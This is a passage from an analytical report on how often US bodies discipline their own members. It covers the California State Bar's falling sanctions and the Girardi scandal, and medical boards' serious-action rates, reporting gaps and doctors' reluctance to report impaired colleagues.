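| Private reproval | 14 | 3 |

(A stayed suspension takes effect only if the lawyer breaks the terms of probation.)

The latest fall was entirely in penalties milder than disbarment. The number of cases behind the sanctions barely changed, from 415 to 398, so the bar seems to have concentrated on lawyers with several cases against them.

Diversion is an obvious possible cause. The bar began a pilot programme in October 2023 and expanded it in January 2025 to cover offences such as failing to pay court reporters, minor advertising violations and some second drink-driving offences. It closed 745 cases this way in the year to June 2025, 426 through agreements and 319 through warning letters. The bar usually monitors these lawyers for 270 days and reopens the complaint if they don't meet the conditions. By the end of that year, 558 had completed the programme and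 21 had failed.

However, diverting new complaints can explain only part of the fall in sanctions, because most of those sanctions came from cases that were several years old. The number of lawyers facing a formal notice of charges had already dropped from 154 to 98 in the year to June 2024. The pilot may have contributed to that drop, but so may a staff shortage. The bar has been cutting posts, and state law requires it to leave 15% of them vacant by April 2027. The bar says diversion is partly meant to save staff time.

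Early figures for 2026 suggest no rebound. In the first three months, 12 lawyers lost their licences and 17 received suspensions or probation, according to the Fullerton Observer's *Attorneys Disbarred in Q1 2026 for Multimillion-Dollar COVID-19 Vaccine Scheme* (2026). That is slightly below the previous year's pace, excluding reprovals, though one quarter is weak evidence.

### How California compares

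Washington State disciplined 45 lawyers in 2025, according to Washington State Bar News' *2025 Snapshot > WSBA Discipline System Annual Report* (2026). That count includes admonitions, the mildest of the state's four public penalties, but excludes private advisory letters. Washington sent four matters to diversion, about one for every 11 lawyers it disciplined, while California signed 426 diversion agreements, nearly three for every lawyer it disciplined. Some of California's diverted lawyers might have received a reprimand or an admonition in Washington, so comparing sanctions alone would make California look more lenient than it is.

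Massachusetts also uses diversion, but only for minor violations by lawyers with a previously clean record. David Kluft, one of the state's disciplinary lawyers, told The Practice that his office would never offer it if a client had been harmed.

The American Bar Association (ABA) is the only organisation that collects discipline figures nationally, and not every state answers its survey. The 2019 survey counted 2,308 disciplined lawyers, about 0.2% of those in practice, according to the *Profile of the Legal Profession*. Public discipline was most common in Alabama and Iowa and rarest in Alaska and Rhode Island.

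California's 154 disciplined lawyers are 0.06% of the 278,430 lawyers counted in the State Bar of California's *State Bar Releases 2025 Digital Annual Report*. Many may keep a licence without practising, but even if a third do, the rate among those who practise would be 0.08%, less than half the 2019 national figure. Lack of money probably doesn't explain the difference, because California spends over $400 per lawyer on discipline, while Ohio and South Dakota spend less than $100.

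Older national figures were higher. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide* reports that in 2018 states received 83,073 complaints and publicly disciplined 2,872 lawyers, about a quarter of one percent of lawyers. LawNext's *More than 6200 Lawyers Sanctioned* (2005) reports 3,725 public sanctions and 2,495 private ones in 2003. The apparent decline in public sanctions may partly reflect which states replied. Public counts can also miss many sanctions, since 40% of those in 2003 were private.

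### Thomas Girardi and the 205 matters

Girardi practised in California from 1965 and won hundreds of millions of dollars for his clients. He also raised money for politicians and advised governors on judicial appointments. Over 40 years the bar opened 205 disciplinary matters about him, including allegations of theft, perjury and the misuse of trust accounts, where lawyers hold their clients' money. The bar did not publicly discipline him until his firm, Girardi Keese, collapsed.

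That collapse began in December 2020, when another law firm, Edelson, sued Girardi and accused him of embezzling settlement money. Edelson and Girardi Keese had both represented plaintiffs over the 2018 crash of a Lion Air jet. Later that December, a federal judge in Illinois held Girardi in contempt and froze his assets, and Girardi Keese soon went into involuntary bankruptcy. The State Bar filed charges in March 2021. Girardi didn't respond, and the California Supreme Court disbarred him in June 2022. A federal jury convicted him of wire fraud in 2024.

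The bar commissioned two reviews of its own conduct. In the first, the lawyer Alyse Lazar looked for signs of improper influence in 115 of Girardi's case files. She had asked for 130, but the bar couldn't find 15 of them. Lazar found no document showing that Girardi had improperly influenced the outcome of a case, though she questioned how the bar had resolved some of them. Her review covered only the files, where people who take favours rarely record them.

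In a further investigation, Aaron May's law firm, Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg, issued 23 subpoenas, interviewed 74 people and collected more than 950,000 documents, including the financial records of Girardi's bankrupt firm. Its *Independent Investigation for the State Bar of California* (2023) concluded that Girardi's connections had "more likely than not" affected how the bar handled complaints against him. At least nine former employees or board members had ties to Girardi or accepted gifts, travel or meals from him while they served the bar, although some had nothing to do with his cases.

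Thomas Layton, a bar employee, had the closest relationship with Girardi, who was godfather to his daughter. Records from Girardi's firm show payments of more than $600,000 to Layton, his wife and their business while he worked for the bar. The firm also leased him cars, gave him a credit card and employed two of his children. May's team found no evidence that Layton decided any Girardi case, but it did find signs that he had helped Girardi in other ways.

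Two other employees with ties to Girardi took part in decisions to close cases against him. Murray Greenberg, a bar prosecutor for three decades, was involved in closing several cases while attending Girardi's parties, and never disclosed the relationship. He refused to answer the investigators' questions, citing his right against self-incrimination. John Noonen investigated two cases and closed both for insufficient evidence, although his daughter had worked at Girardi's firm and the firm had handled a legal matter for him. An auditor later found that neither case had been properly investigated.

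The bar's leadership also weakened its own safeguards. Joseph Dunn, then executive director, dismissed two senior prosecutors while they were pressing for serious charges against Girardi. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove his motive. Robert Hawley, then a deputy who also served as acting director, secretly wrote analyses that outside lawyers presented as their own. The bar had appointed those lawyers because its own staff had conflicts of interest. One of the analyses concerned Girardi. Hawley recommended closing that case, but the investigators found no sign that he did so because of any tie to Girardi.

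Outside counsel can work well when they are really independent. In 2010 Arizona brought in John Gleason, Colorado's chief disciplinary lawyer, to pursue a case against Andrew Thomas, a county attorney accused of targeting political enemies. Arizona eventually disbarred Thomas and a colleague and suspended a third lawyer.

Witnesses had heard that Girardi could get the bar's leaders removed, and May's team could not establish whether this was true. But on at least one occasion Girardi used his connections to discourage people from complaining, telling them that a complaint would go nowhere.

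Bribery and friendship probably don't account for all 205 matters. Greenberg and Noonen handled only some of them. May's firm did not try to explain the bar's failure as a whole, but it thought Girardi's stature had probably made a case against him look hard to win. Law360's *The Bar's Unasked Question About Race and Atty Discipline* reports that the bar has also acknowledged that its investigators concentrated on "low-hanging fruit", typically solo practitioners and lawyers in small practices. Prosecutors with limited time may have preferred several easy cases to a long one against a rich opponent, even if nobody had bribed them.

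California has since made several changes:

- The bar tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in 2022 and introduced formal training. Its earlier policies had not explicitly barred staff from taking gifts from the lawyers they regulated.
- Since 2023, lawyers have had to report certain kinds of serious misconduct by colleagues.
- A programme that began in the year to June 2023 trains lawyers in keeping trust account records and requires them to report more about those accounts.
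- In 2026 the bar began mandatory reviews of how selected firms handle client money. The first results were to cover 100 trust accounts, as August (2026), in *State Bar begins review of select law firms' handling of clients' money*, reported.

The account reviews reduce the reliance on complaints, which better conflict rules do not. A reviewer can find missing money before the client notices, without anyone having to file a complaint against a powerful lawyer. It is too early to know how much misconduct the reviews will uncover.

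### Solo practitioners and large firms

Lawyers who work alone make up 30% of the profession but received 56% of the public discipline in data that the legal scholar Kyle Rozema assembled on 672,000 lawyers, according to the ABA Journal's *Using data, law prof finds many disciplined lawyers represent consumers*. They are therefore about three times as likely to receive public discipline as lawyers in firms. In Illinois, 60% of the lawyers disciplined in 2024 worked alone, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Highlights from the Illinois Attorney Registration & Disciplinary Commission's 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

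This could be favouritism towards big firms, but there are other explanations. A solo practitioner has no colleague to notice a missed deadline or cover during an illness, and a third of the disciplined lawyers in Illinois had problems with substance abuse or mental health. A company can also threaten to take its business elsewhere, while a divorcing parent who has already paid a solo practitioner may have no one to turn to but the bar.

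A study of California published in the year to June 2025 found only weak evidence that prosecutors single out solo practitioners for investigation. Investigation rates averaged about 35% across sectors and firm sizes, and were only slightly higher for solo practitioners, in-house lawyers and those at smaller firms. Large firms could still have an advantage if they settle disputes before the client complains, or if they pay for a better defence after the investigation stage.

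Famous lawyers do lose their licences when their conduct is already public. Rudy Giuliani and John Eastman were disbarred after their efforts to overturn the 2020 presidential election, which came to light without client complaints. The State Bar Court found Eastman culpable on 10 of 11 charges in March 2024, according to the State Bar of California's *Attorney John Eastman Disbarred by the California Supreme Court*. He was disbarred in April 2026. In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the disbarment, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Docket for 26-336* (2026). Such cases are weak evidence of how a bar treats ordinary theft or neglect by a prominent lawyer. Girardi was just as prominent, but his clients' complaints attracted much less attention.

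### Racial disparities in California

A 2019 bar study of 28 years of discipline found that 3.2% of Black male lawyers had received probation, more than three times the rate for white men, according to Above the Law's *Study Finds That Bar Discipline Is Totally Racist Shocking Absolutely No One* (2019).

One explanation was that staff could see how many earlier complaints a lawyer had received, including dismissed ones. A long list of dismissed complaints makes a new one look more serious, so a group of lawyers whose clients complain more often will face more investigations even if the staff treat everyone alike. In 2020 the bar hid nearly 400,000 closed cases from the staff who screen new complaints. These cases were more than five years old and had ended without public discipline. The share of men with ten or more visible complaints then fell from 45% to 11% among Black men and from 37%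 to 11% among Latino men.

The follow-up study found that investigation rates declined for every group but remained higher for Black and Latino men than for white men. After the researchers accounted for differences between individual lawyers, the racial gap in disbarment almost disappeared, but Black and Latino men were still more likely to receive probation. The gap in probation could come from bias or from differences the researchers did not measure.

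If the bar hides old complaints from its staff, they may miss a serial offender. Girardi's record consisted almost entirely of complaints that the bar had closed without public discipline, and a long run of these should make an investigator suspicious. But staff who see old complaints may treat some lawyers unfairly.

The disciplined lawyers in the year to June 2025 differed from the profession as a whole:

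| Group | Active lawyers | Lawyers with a complaint | Disciplined lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Asian | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Men | 54% | 64% | 77% |
| Women | 43% | 31% | 18% |

Black lawyers were about 3% of both active and disciplined lawyers. Only 21 of the 154 disciplined lawyers were Latino and four were Black, so a few cases could change these shares substantially. For Latino lawyers, most of the gap arose after the complaint, which suggests that the bar should look for causes in investigations, charges and penalties as well as in who complains.

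The bar also proposed erasing disciplinary records other than disbarments after eight years, partly to reduce the effects of these disparities. The state supreme court rejected the proposal in October 2025 without giving reasons, according to Marshall Dennehey's *California Supreme Court Rejects Automatic Expungement of Attorney Disciplinary Records* (2026).

### Does it help to hire a lawyer?

Researchers who examined more than 2,000 recent cases in California found that accused lawyers who had their own lawyer were less likely to be disciplined, and received milder penalties when they were. Good representation plausibly helps, since a defence lawyer knows which evidence matters and can negotiate a penalty. But lawyers who can afford counsel may differ in other ways, such as having better records or less serious cases, so representation may not explain the whole difference.

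In 2020 the bar began sending accused lawyers a notice about the possible consequences and the benefits of counsel. The notices made no substantial difference to how many hired counsel. Representation did rise over the period, from 15% to 23% among white lawyers and from 14% to 18% among Black lawyers, so the gap grew from one percentage point to five.

### Where disciplined lawyers go next

Rozema found that 4.4% of lawyers had been disciplined. This is consistent with the 0.2% in the national survey, because the survey counts a single year and a lawyer can practise for decades. Half of the disciplined lawyers who kept their licences offended again.

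After being disciplined, many lawyers left firms to work alone. At midsize and large firms, disciplined lawyers were a third more likely to leave than their colleagues, especially if they were junior or if nobody else at the firm had a disciplinary record. Many disciplined lawyers also moved into fields such as criminal and family law, where clients often know little about how to judge a lawyer's work.

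The figures on solo practitioners therefore include some lawyers who were working in firms when they first got into trouble, and whose later offences add to the solo total. A suspension can also protect the public for only a few months, after which the lawyer returns to work with less supervision and more vulnerable clients. A bar could reduce that risk by requiring supervision after the suspension, but a higher sanction rate alone would not reduce it.

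## How often do medical boards discipline doctors?

American medical boards took 1,196 serious disciplinary actions in 2023, according to Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*. From 2021 to 2023 they averaged 0.81 a year for every 1,000 licensed doctors, or about one for every 1,200. The rate in Ohio was almost 11 times the rate in neighbouring Indiana, a far larger gap than any likely difference in how doctors behave. Medical boards had taken no recorded action against nearly half of the doctors whose hospitals had suspended or limited their work for more than 30 days.

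### Who sits on a medical board

State medical boards are government agencies, but doctors hold most of the seats on nearly all of them. Arizona's board has eight doctors and four public members (Arizona Medical Board, 2025). Governors usually choose the members, often after consulting the state medical association. Members receive little or no pay and fit board meetings around their own practice.

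The 50 states and the District of Columbia have 64 medical boards in total. Thirteen states have two, one for doctors with an M.D. and one for osteopathic doctors (D.O.s), who train at different schools but can also practise medicine. The rest have one each.

Doctors also pay for most of medical boards' work. In California, licence renewal fees are the board's main source of revenue, according to the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025*. Board members who are doctors therefore have a reason to keep fees low, and low fees mean fewer investigators. Law and Hansen found that boards with more staff discipline doctors more often.

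### From complaint to order

Boards mostly wait for someone to complain before investigating. In a 2024 survey of doctors by the medical website Medscape, patients and their families had triggered 34% of board investigations and other doctors 24% (Becker's ASC Review, *25% of physicians have faced a medical board investigation at least once*). About a quarter of the doctors surveyed had been investigated at least once. That may be too high for the profession as a whole, since doctors who have been investigated have more reason to answer a survey about it.

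Allensworth and Gallagher, who studied medical discipline in Tennessee and Britain, describe the usual procedure. A consulting doctor first screens the complaint. If the doctor lets it through, investigators collect patient records and interview witnesses. Another consultant, or a panel made up mostly of doctors, then decides whether to go further. The board's lawyer can send a private warning letter or bring formal charges. After charges, the lawyer and the accused doctor try to negotiate a consent order that sets out the facts and the penalty. The board must approve the order.

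If the board and the doctor can't agree, there is a hearing. In most states, board members decide both what happened and what the penalty should be. Elsewhere, an administrative judge hears the case and proposes a decision, but the board makes the final one. Most boards need only find that a violation is more likely than not, a lower standard than the California bar and the House use. The doctor can appeal to a court, which can throw out a penalty but can't make it heavier.

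Doctors can therefore stop a case at screening, after the investigation or at judgment. In most states, public members vote only at judgment, where they are usually in the minority.

When patients are in immediate danger, a board can suspend a doctor before holding a hearing. The Maryland Board of Physicians suspended an osteopathic doctor this way on 19 November 2026 and affirmed the suspension two weeks later.

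### The National Practitioner Data Bank

Most national figures on medical discipline come from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that has collected reports since September 1990. Insurers must report every malpractice payment they make on behalf of a doctor. Hospitals must report when they restrict a doctor's clinical privileges (the right to treat patients there) for more than 30 days. State boards must report their disciplinary actions. Researchers can download the records with names removed, but patients can't look up their own doctor.

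Hospitals have to check the Data Bank before they take on a doctor and every two years afterwards, but medical boards don't have to check it. A board can pay $2.50 per doctor a year to be alerted within 24 hours of any new report, which would cost a board of Indiana's size about $80,000 a year. In 2023, 32 boards had not enrolled any doctors in this service.

The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* describes another source for those boards, a service that notifies a board within a day when another state has disciplined a doctor the board licenses. But the service doesn't offer the Data Bank's full record of malpractice payments and hospital restrictions.

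Oshel and Steinbrook want Congress to make enrolment compulsory. Their own ranking gives little reason to think that alerts alone would produce more discipline. Of the four ranked boards that had enrolled nearly all their doctors, Wyoming's came 13th out of 54, Florida's two boards came 16th and 28th, and Massachusetts came 38th. (The text of their report puts all of these except Wyoming in the top 20, which doesn't match their table.)

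The Data Bank has gaps too. An insurer need not report a payment if the patient never demanded money in writing, and settling in a hospital's name can keep the doctor's name out of the records. Some hospitals let a doctor resign just before an investigation begins so that the hospital has nothing to report. As a result, the records leave out some of the doctors a board would most want to know about.

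### How the ranking works

Steinbrook and Oshel, a former Data Bank official, published the ranking in October 2024 for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that has for more than 20 years pressed boards to be stricter. They divided each board's average number of serious actions over three years by the number of doctors licensed there in 2022. They left out boards with fewer than 5,000 doctors, because one or two extra cases can greatly change a small board's rate.

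An action counted as serious if it clearly affected the doctor's ability to practise. This included revocations, suspensions, restrictions and refusals to renew a licence, but not reprimands or fines. It also included doctors giving up their licences while under investigation, though the House's sanction count would leave out a similar departure.

Probation does not count as a serious action either. The stated reason is that most conditions of probation, such as having a chaperone present during pelvic examinations, are unenforceable and often make no difference to a doctor's work. Excluding probation is defensible, but it changes the result a lot. An earlier edition included it and found 2.92 serious actions per 1,000 doctors in 2008 (Claims Journal, 2009). Part of the gap between that figure and 0.81 comes from the change in definition, so comparing the two would overstate any increase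 in leniency.

In 2012, medical boards took 9,219 actions of all kinds, affecting 4,479 doctors, but revoked only about 275 licences, according to The Hospitalist.

| Board | Serious actions a year, 2021–2023 | Per 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 97 | 1.82 |
| Wisconsin | 48 | 1.49 |
| Illinois | 77 | 1.35 |
| New York | 110 | 1.02 |
| Tennessee (M.D.) | 20 | 0.77 |
| California (M.D.) | 113 | 0.73 |
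| Pennsylvania (M.D.) | 14 | 0.26 |
| Georgia | 10 | 0.24 |
| Indiana | 5 | 0.17 |
| All 64 boards | 1,245 | 0.81 |

California data allow a rough comparison with lawyers. The state's bar disbarred or actually suspended 127 lawyers in the year to June 2025, or 0.46 per 1,000, compared with 0.73 serious actions per 1,000 doctors in the state. The medical figure includes licence restrictions, which have no close equivalent in the bar's count, so the real gap may be smaller.

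These rates count licences rather than individual doctors. About a quarter of American doctors are licensed in more than one state, and the ranking counts them once in each. A board tends to have a low rate if many of its licence holders live and work elsewhere, because it hears from few of their patients.

Nationally, serious actions fell from 1,489 in 2017 to 1,196 in 2023. Most of the drop came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted both medical care and the boards' work, and the number has not recovered. The apparent decline since 2021 is less certain because boards often report late. When Oshel and Steinbrook rechecked their 2021 figures with newer data, they found 100 more actions from 11 boards, including 26 from New York. A similar number of late reports for 2023 would erase the decline since 2021.

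### Do doctors behave worse in Ohio than in Indiana?

Oshel and Steinbrook assume that misconduct is equally common in every state and attribute all the differences in the ranking to the boards. That assumption can't be literally true. Liu and Hyman (2021), in *Physician Licensing and Discipline*, found that male doctors in Indiana were more likely than women to face discipline for sexual misconduct and for diverting drugs to illegal use. Doctors from foreign medical schools were more likely to face it for negligence and less likely for drug and alcohol abuse. If these patterns reflect behaviour, states with different mixes of doctors will have somewhat different rates of misconduct.

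Indiana's medical board took 16 serious actions in three years. At the national rate, it would have taken about 78. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but it is unclear whether other differences between states could.

Malpractice records offer a partial check on whether states with more discipline have worse doctors. *Bad Doctors* (Hyman, 2019) reports, from data spanning several decades, that 0.96% of doctors in Illinois and 0.94% in Indiana had three or more paid malpractice claims. Yet the Illinois board's recent rate of serious discipline was eight times Indiana's. The claims mostly predate the ranking, the two states have different malpractice laws, and malpractice claims reveal little about drug dealing or sexual abuse. Still, an eightfold difference in misconduct would probably show up to some degree in the malpractice records.

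Discipline by some boards has also changed faster than their doctors' conduct could have. Wisconsin was among the ten lowest states for discipline in six consecutive rankings up to 2008, according to Claims Journal, and is now third highest. In Massachusetts, serious actions fell from 113 in 2019–2021 to 57 in 2021–2023. Claims Journal (2005) reported that a state law, the Mcare Act, led to a sharp rise in the Pennsylvania medical board's actions in 2004.

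A study in *BMJ Quality & Safety* also found large gaps between states. Gavin's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* reports that, after statistical adjustment, the share of doctors who had faced discipline or paid a malpractice claim was four times higher in some states than in others. The researchers attributed the gaps to differences in rules, procedures and resources. But they too assumed that doctors' behaviour probably does not vary fourfold, so their study is stronger evidence that the gaps exist than of what causes them.

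The assumption that doctors commit misconduct at the same rate in every state is best treated as an approximation. It is good enough to conclude that Ohio and Indiana enforce their rules very differently, but too rough to distinguish the board ranked 20th from the one ranked 30th.

### The boards' reply

The Federation of State Medical Boards objected to the previous edition in August 2023, and its objection also applies to the current one. Its spokesman, Joe Knickrehm, said in Medical Economics' *Report on state-level physician discipline may be misleading* that counting only serious actions leaves out reprimands and fines, which "are often enough to stop problem behaviors". He added that boards work under different laws and budgets. The federation agreed with Public Citizen that boards need more money and staff.

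The ranking leaves out private warnings, which outnumber public discipline by about eight to one in medicine, according to research that Allensworth and Gallagher cite. A board might rank low because its early warnings prevented conduct that would later have required a suspension.

But the federation gave no figures showing that low-ranked boards do more of this than high-ranked ones, and outsiders can't check because the warnings are private. Another study that Allensworth and Gallagher cite found that doctors who returned to practice after a moderate or severe sanction were over 20 times more likely to face new discipline than doctors with a clean record. This makes it unwise to assume that milder penalties work, though it doesn't prove that they fail, since boards may watch these doctors more closely and the doctors were a worse risk to begin with.

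Boards near the top of the ranking have viewed the method more favorably. When Wisconsin ranked eighth in the previous edition, its board's chairman, Sheldon Wasserman, called the ranking "an important measurement", according to the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients*.

Nobody has established the right rate. If every board had matched Ohio's rate, boards would have taken 2,803 serious actions in 2023 instead of 1,196. Kentucky's rate was even higher in 2017–2019, at 2.29 per 1,000, but Oshel and Steinbrook concede that there is no evidence even that rate is enough to protect patients.

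### Did Pennsylvania really stop disciplining doctors?

Pennsylvania's M.D. board licenses almost 56,000 doctors. According to the Data Bank, it took 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023, a trend Oshel and Steinbrook called "particularly alarming".

According to a footnote, the Data Bank confirmed that it had received no new reports of serious actions from the board for 2023, and in July 2024 it listed all of Pennsylvania's licensing boards as complying with the reporting rules. So the zero isn't a research error, but it could still leave out actions that the board took and never reported, because the Data Bank was only confirming what was in its own files.

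The state's own records contradict the zero. The Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists these penalties from the same board:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocations | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Suspensions | 27 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| Licences surrendered | 30 | 10 | 11 | 29 | 28 |
| Total | 61 | 29 | 33 | 55 | 49 |
| Serious actions in the Data Bank | 30 | 13 | 0 | – | – |

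The state's totals don't separate doctors from the other professionals the board licenses, such as physician assistants, which may be why they are about twice the Data Bank's in 2021 and 2022. All 33 penalties in 2023 could have fallen on people who were not doctors, but that is very unlikely. The count for Pennsylvania's separate osteopathic board also dropped to zero that year, after 12 actions in 2021 and five in 2022. A fault in the state's reporting would explain both zeros much better than two boards stopping discipline at the same time.

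Pennsylvania's zero for 2023 is probably wrong. If doctors received the same share of the penalties that year as in the two previous years, the M.D. board took about 16 serious actions. Its three-year rate would then be 0.35 per 1,000 instead of 0.26, still near the bottom of the ranking. Even if every penalty in the table had been against a doctor, the rate would be 0.73, just below the national average.

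The table also shows that the board closed 18,447 cases over the five years and imposed 227 of these penalties, or 1.2 for every 100 cases. As with lawyers, many of the complaints may have been unfounded.

### Figures since 2023

In July 2026 Public Citizen was still featuring the 2021–2023 ranking, so more recent evidence comes from individual states. Pennsylvania's penalties rose after 2023, as the table shows, but stayed below their 2021 level. North Carolina's board now opens over 70% more investigations a year than it did in 2020, according to its *2025 NC Medical Board Annual Report* (2026). It opened a record 3,664 cases in 2024, when it had 62,047 licence holders of all kinds (the board's *2024 Annual Report Video Transcript*). The number of cases a board takes on can therefore grow quickly, though more investigations need not lead to more sanctions.

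Boards often discipline doctors after another body has already acted. The Texas Medical Board (2025) disciplined 24 doctors at its June 2025 meeting, and seven of the orders stemmed from peer review or from action by another state. In 2026 Maryland's board put a doctor on probation until Iowa's board ends the probation it imposed in September. Such orders protect patients from a doctor who moves, but they add to the sanction count without uncovering new misconduct.

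### What Tennessee did with the doctors it disciplined

Rankings based on penalty counts don't show what the doctors had done. To find out, Allensworth and Gallagher read the orders in 264 public disciplinary cases that Tennessee's medical board decided from 2016 to 2020, and classified each case by offence and penalty. The offences included fraud, sexual misconduct, improper prescribing, malpractice and criminal convictions, and one case could involve several.

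In 56% of the cases the doctor had to stop practising at least temporarily, through suspension, revocation, surrender of the licence or retirement. In the rest the doctor kept working, with a penalty such as a reprimand, a fine, compulsory training or probation. Doctors had to stop in 67% of the sexual misconduct cases and 63% of the fraud cases. Only a third of the sexual misconduct cases ended in revocation, and Tennessee's revocations are often temporary. Almost two-thirds of the doctors the board found to have prescribed improperly stayed in practice, during a period when more than 10,000 people in Tennessee died of drug overdoses.

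Allensworth and Gallagher compared these results with 218 decisions from 2019 and 2020 by the tribunal that judges doctors in Britain, where 88% of cases ended in a severe penalty. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because British regulators settle minor cases before they reach the tribunal, while Tennessee's figures include them. But the mix of offences doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appears within categories. In Britain, 95% of sexual misconduct cases and 89% of fraud cases ended in a severe penalty. However, Tennessee took serious public action against a larger share of its doctors than Britain did. Allensworth and Gallagher think American doctors may misbehave more, partly because they can profit from it, but had no direct measure of that.

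Michael Lapaglia's case shows how a board can keep giving a doctor another chance. In 2014 he pleaded no contest to state charges of dealing in prescription drugs and marijuana from his home. The board put him on probation and took away his authority to prescribe controlled drugs. While on probation he began selling prescriptions in another doctor's name for $300 in cash, and later forged that doctor's signature. He pleaded guilty to two federal felonies, and the board suspended him.

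In July 2019 three board members, two of them practising doctors, met to decide whether Lapaglia could practise again. Nobody told them about an earlier disciplinary case in North Carolina over an inappropriate relationship with a 16-year-old patient. They also weren't told that he had medically paralysed drug suspects so that police could have them searched, which a federal appeals court had condemned. One member, on his second day in the job, said he had seen "someone who has a good heart". The board gave Lapaglia his licence back with fewer restrictions than he had before the forgeries.

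Other doctors also got another chance after long delays in discipline. In 2013 the same board learned of an obstetrician who had apparently traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. It revoked his licence in 2017 and reinstated it in 2018.

Allensworth and Gallagher chose these cases because they are shocking, so the cases can't show how often such decisions happen. The 264 coded cases are better evidence, but they include only doctors whom the board publicly disciplined. The study measures how severely Tennessee punished doctors after finding misconduct and doesn't cover the complaints the board dismissed. The two sides also negotiate the facts stated in consent orders, so some offences may look milder than they were.

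### Doctors with many malpractice payments

Liu and Hyman looked for cases that Indiana's medical board had missed by starting from another record of problems with doctors. In their 2021 study of licensing data from 1972 to 2015, the board had disciplined only 1.2% of doctors. Drug diversion, substance abuse and sexual misconduct made up 60% of the disciplinary actions.

Liu and Hyman (2019), in *Targeting Bad Doctors*, matched discipline with malpractice claims from 1975 to 2015 for almost 30,000 Indiana doctors. Few doctors had been in trouble with both systems, but those with more past claims were more likely to face discipline, especially if the claims had led to payment. Hyman's figures for Indiana and Illinois show the pattern:

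| Paid malpractice claims | Indiana doctors | Share disciplined | Illinois doctors | Share disciplined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27,129 | 1.3% | 72,567 | 2.1% |
| One | 2,070 | 3.5% | 4,564 | 7.0% |
| Two | 460 | 4.6% | 1,248 | 10.1% |
| Three or more | 280 | 12.5% | 759 | 18.8% |

Indiana doctors with three or more paid claims were over nine times as likely to have a disciplinary record as doctors with no paid claims. Even so, seven out of eight doctors with three or more paid claims had no disciplinary record.

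National figures are similar. By the end of 2023, 9,837 doctors had five or more malpractice payments in the Data Bank, and 75% of them had never faced any reported board action, not even a reprimand.

How badly this reflects on the boards depends on how strongly a payment suggests that the doctor made an error. The federation points out that insurers may settle a weak claim without asking the doctor, and that some specialties attract far more lawsuits than others. Research that Hyman cites found that 28% of claims with no evidence of a medical error still ended in payment. One payment is therefore poor evidence against a doctor, but several are much better evidence, because Hyman and his colleagues found that two paid claims are extremely unlikely to result from chance alone, even after allowing for specialty.

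The two systems also look for different things. Malpractice suits are about careless treatment, while most of Indiana's discipline concerned drugs, alcohol and sex. An incompetent surgeon with no personal misconduct may pay malpractice claims repeatedly without doing anything that such a board usually punishes. Priorities vary by board, and in North Carolina quality of care was the leading cause of board action in 2024. But where boards do focus on personal conduct, the low overlap between the two systems points to a gap in what boards look for, and that gap could have causes other than doctors protecting their friends.

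### Doctors whom hospitals restricted

Hospital restrictions are harder to dismiss than malpractice payments, because other doctors have usually examined the case. The Data Bank had reports of hospitals and similar organisations restricting 17,054 doctors for more than 30 days. Boards had at some point taken action against 51.8% of them, leaving about 8,200 with no board action. Boards had acted against 54.1% of the 933 doctors whom hospitals had judged an immediate threat to health or safety, leaving about 430 with no board action.

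Some of the inaction may be reasonable. Hospital decisions can reflect personal rivalry, as Hyman warns, and a restriction may concern one procedure that the doctor no longer performs. Boards may have sent private warnings, and some of the newest cases were probably still open. But the figures also overstate how often boards responded, since they count any public action at any point in a doctor's career, including a reprimand for something unrelated. And the near-identical rate for doctors whom hospitals considered an immediate threat is hard to defend, because a board that weighed the seriousness of each case should have acted against far more of them.

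Doctors who judge their colleagues in hospitals also belong to the profession, but they acted in thousands of cases in which medical boards took no public action. Membership of the profession therefore can't by itself explain why boards hold back.

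## Why do insiders spare their colleagues?

In a 2009 survey, a third of the American doctors who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague had not reported the most recent case. The best-documented reason insiders spare each other is that speaking up can hurt the person who does it, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. Economists have also worked out how a self-policing body could gain by hiding misconduct or not looking for it, but there is much less direct evidence that real bodies reason this way. Some apparent leniency has innocent causes, such as weak complaints and overworked staff.

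### What doctors do when they know

For *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010), DesRoches, Rao and colleagues sent a questionnaire and $20 to 3,500 doctors, 500 from each of seven specialties. Of the 2,938 who were eligible, 1,891 (64%) replied.

Seventeen percent, or 309 doctors, had direct personal knowledge of a doctor in their own hospital, group or practice who had been impaired or incompetent in the past three years. "Impaired" covers problems such as drinking, drug use and mental illness. Of the 309, 204 (67%) had reported the most recent such colleague to a hospital, professional society or other authority. The survey also asked all 309 whether they had ever kept quiet during those years for any of several reasons:

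| Reason for not reporting | Doctors | Share of the 309 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else was dealing with it | 58 | 19% |
| Nothing would happen | 46 | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 36 | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 30 | 10% |
| The colleague would be punished too severely | 27 | 9% |

(Doctors could give more than one reason. The shares include doctors who always reported, so each reason was more common among those who had kept quiet.)

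The most common reason doctors gave for not reporting a colleague was that they thought someone else was handling it. This has little to do with loyalty, and sometimes they may have been right. If two doctors know about the same colleague and each independently has a 67% chance of reporting, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will. But if each assumes the other is handling it, the colleague may go unreported. The survey therefore can't show what share of dangerous doctors nobody reported. It also doesn't show how many reports reached a medical board, since a doctor who told the hospital counted as having reported.

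Weak enforcement may sustain itself, because doctors who expect nothing to come of a report file fewer of them, which leaves the board with fewer cases to act on. DesRoches and colleagues suggest telling doctors who report a colleague, in confidence, what happened as a result.

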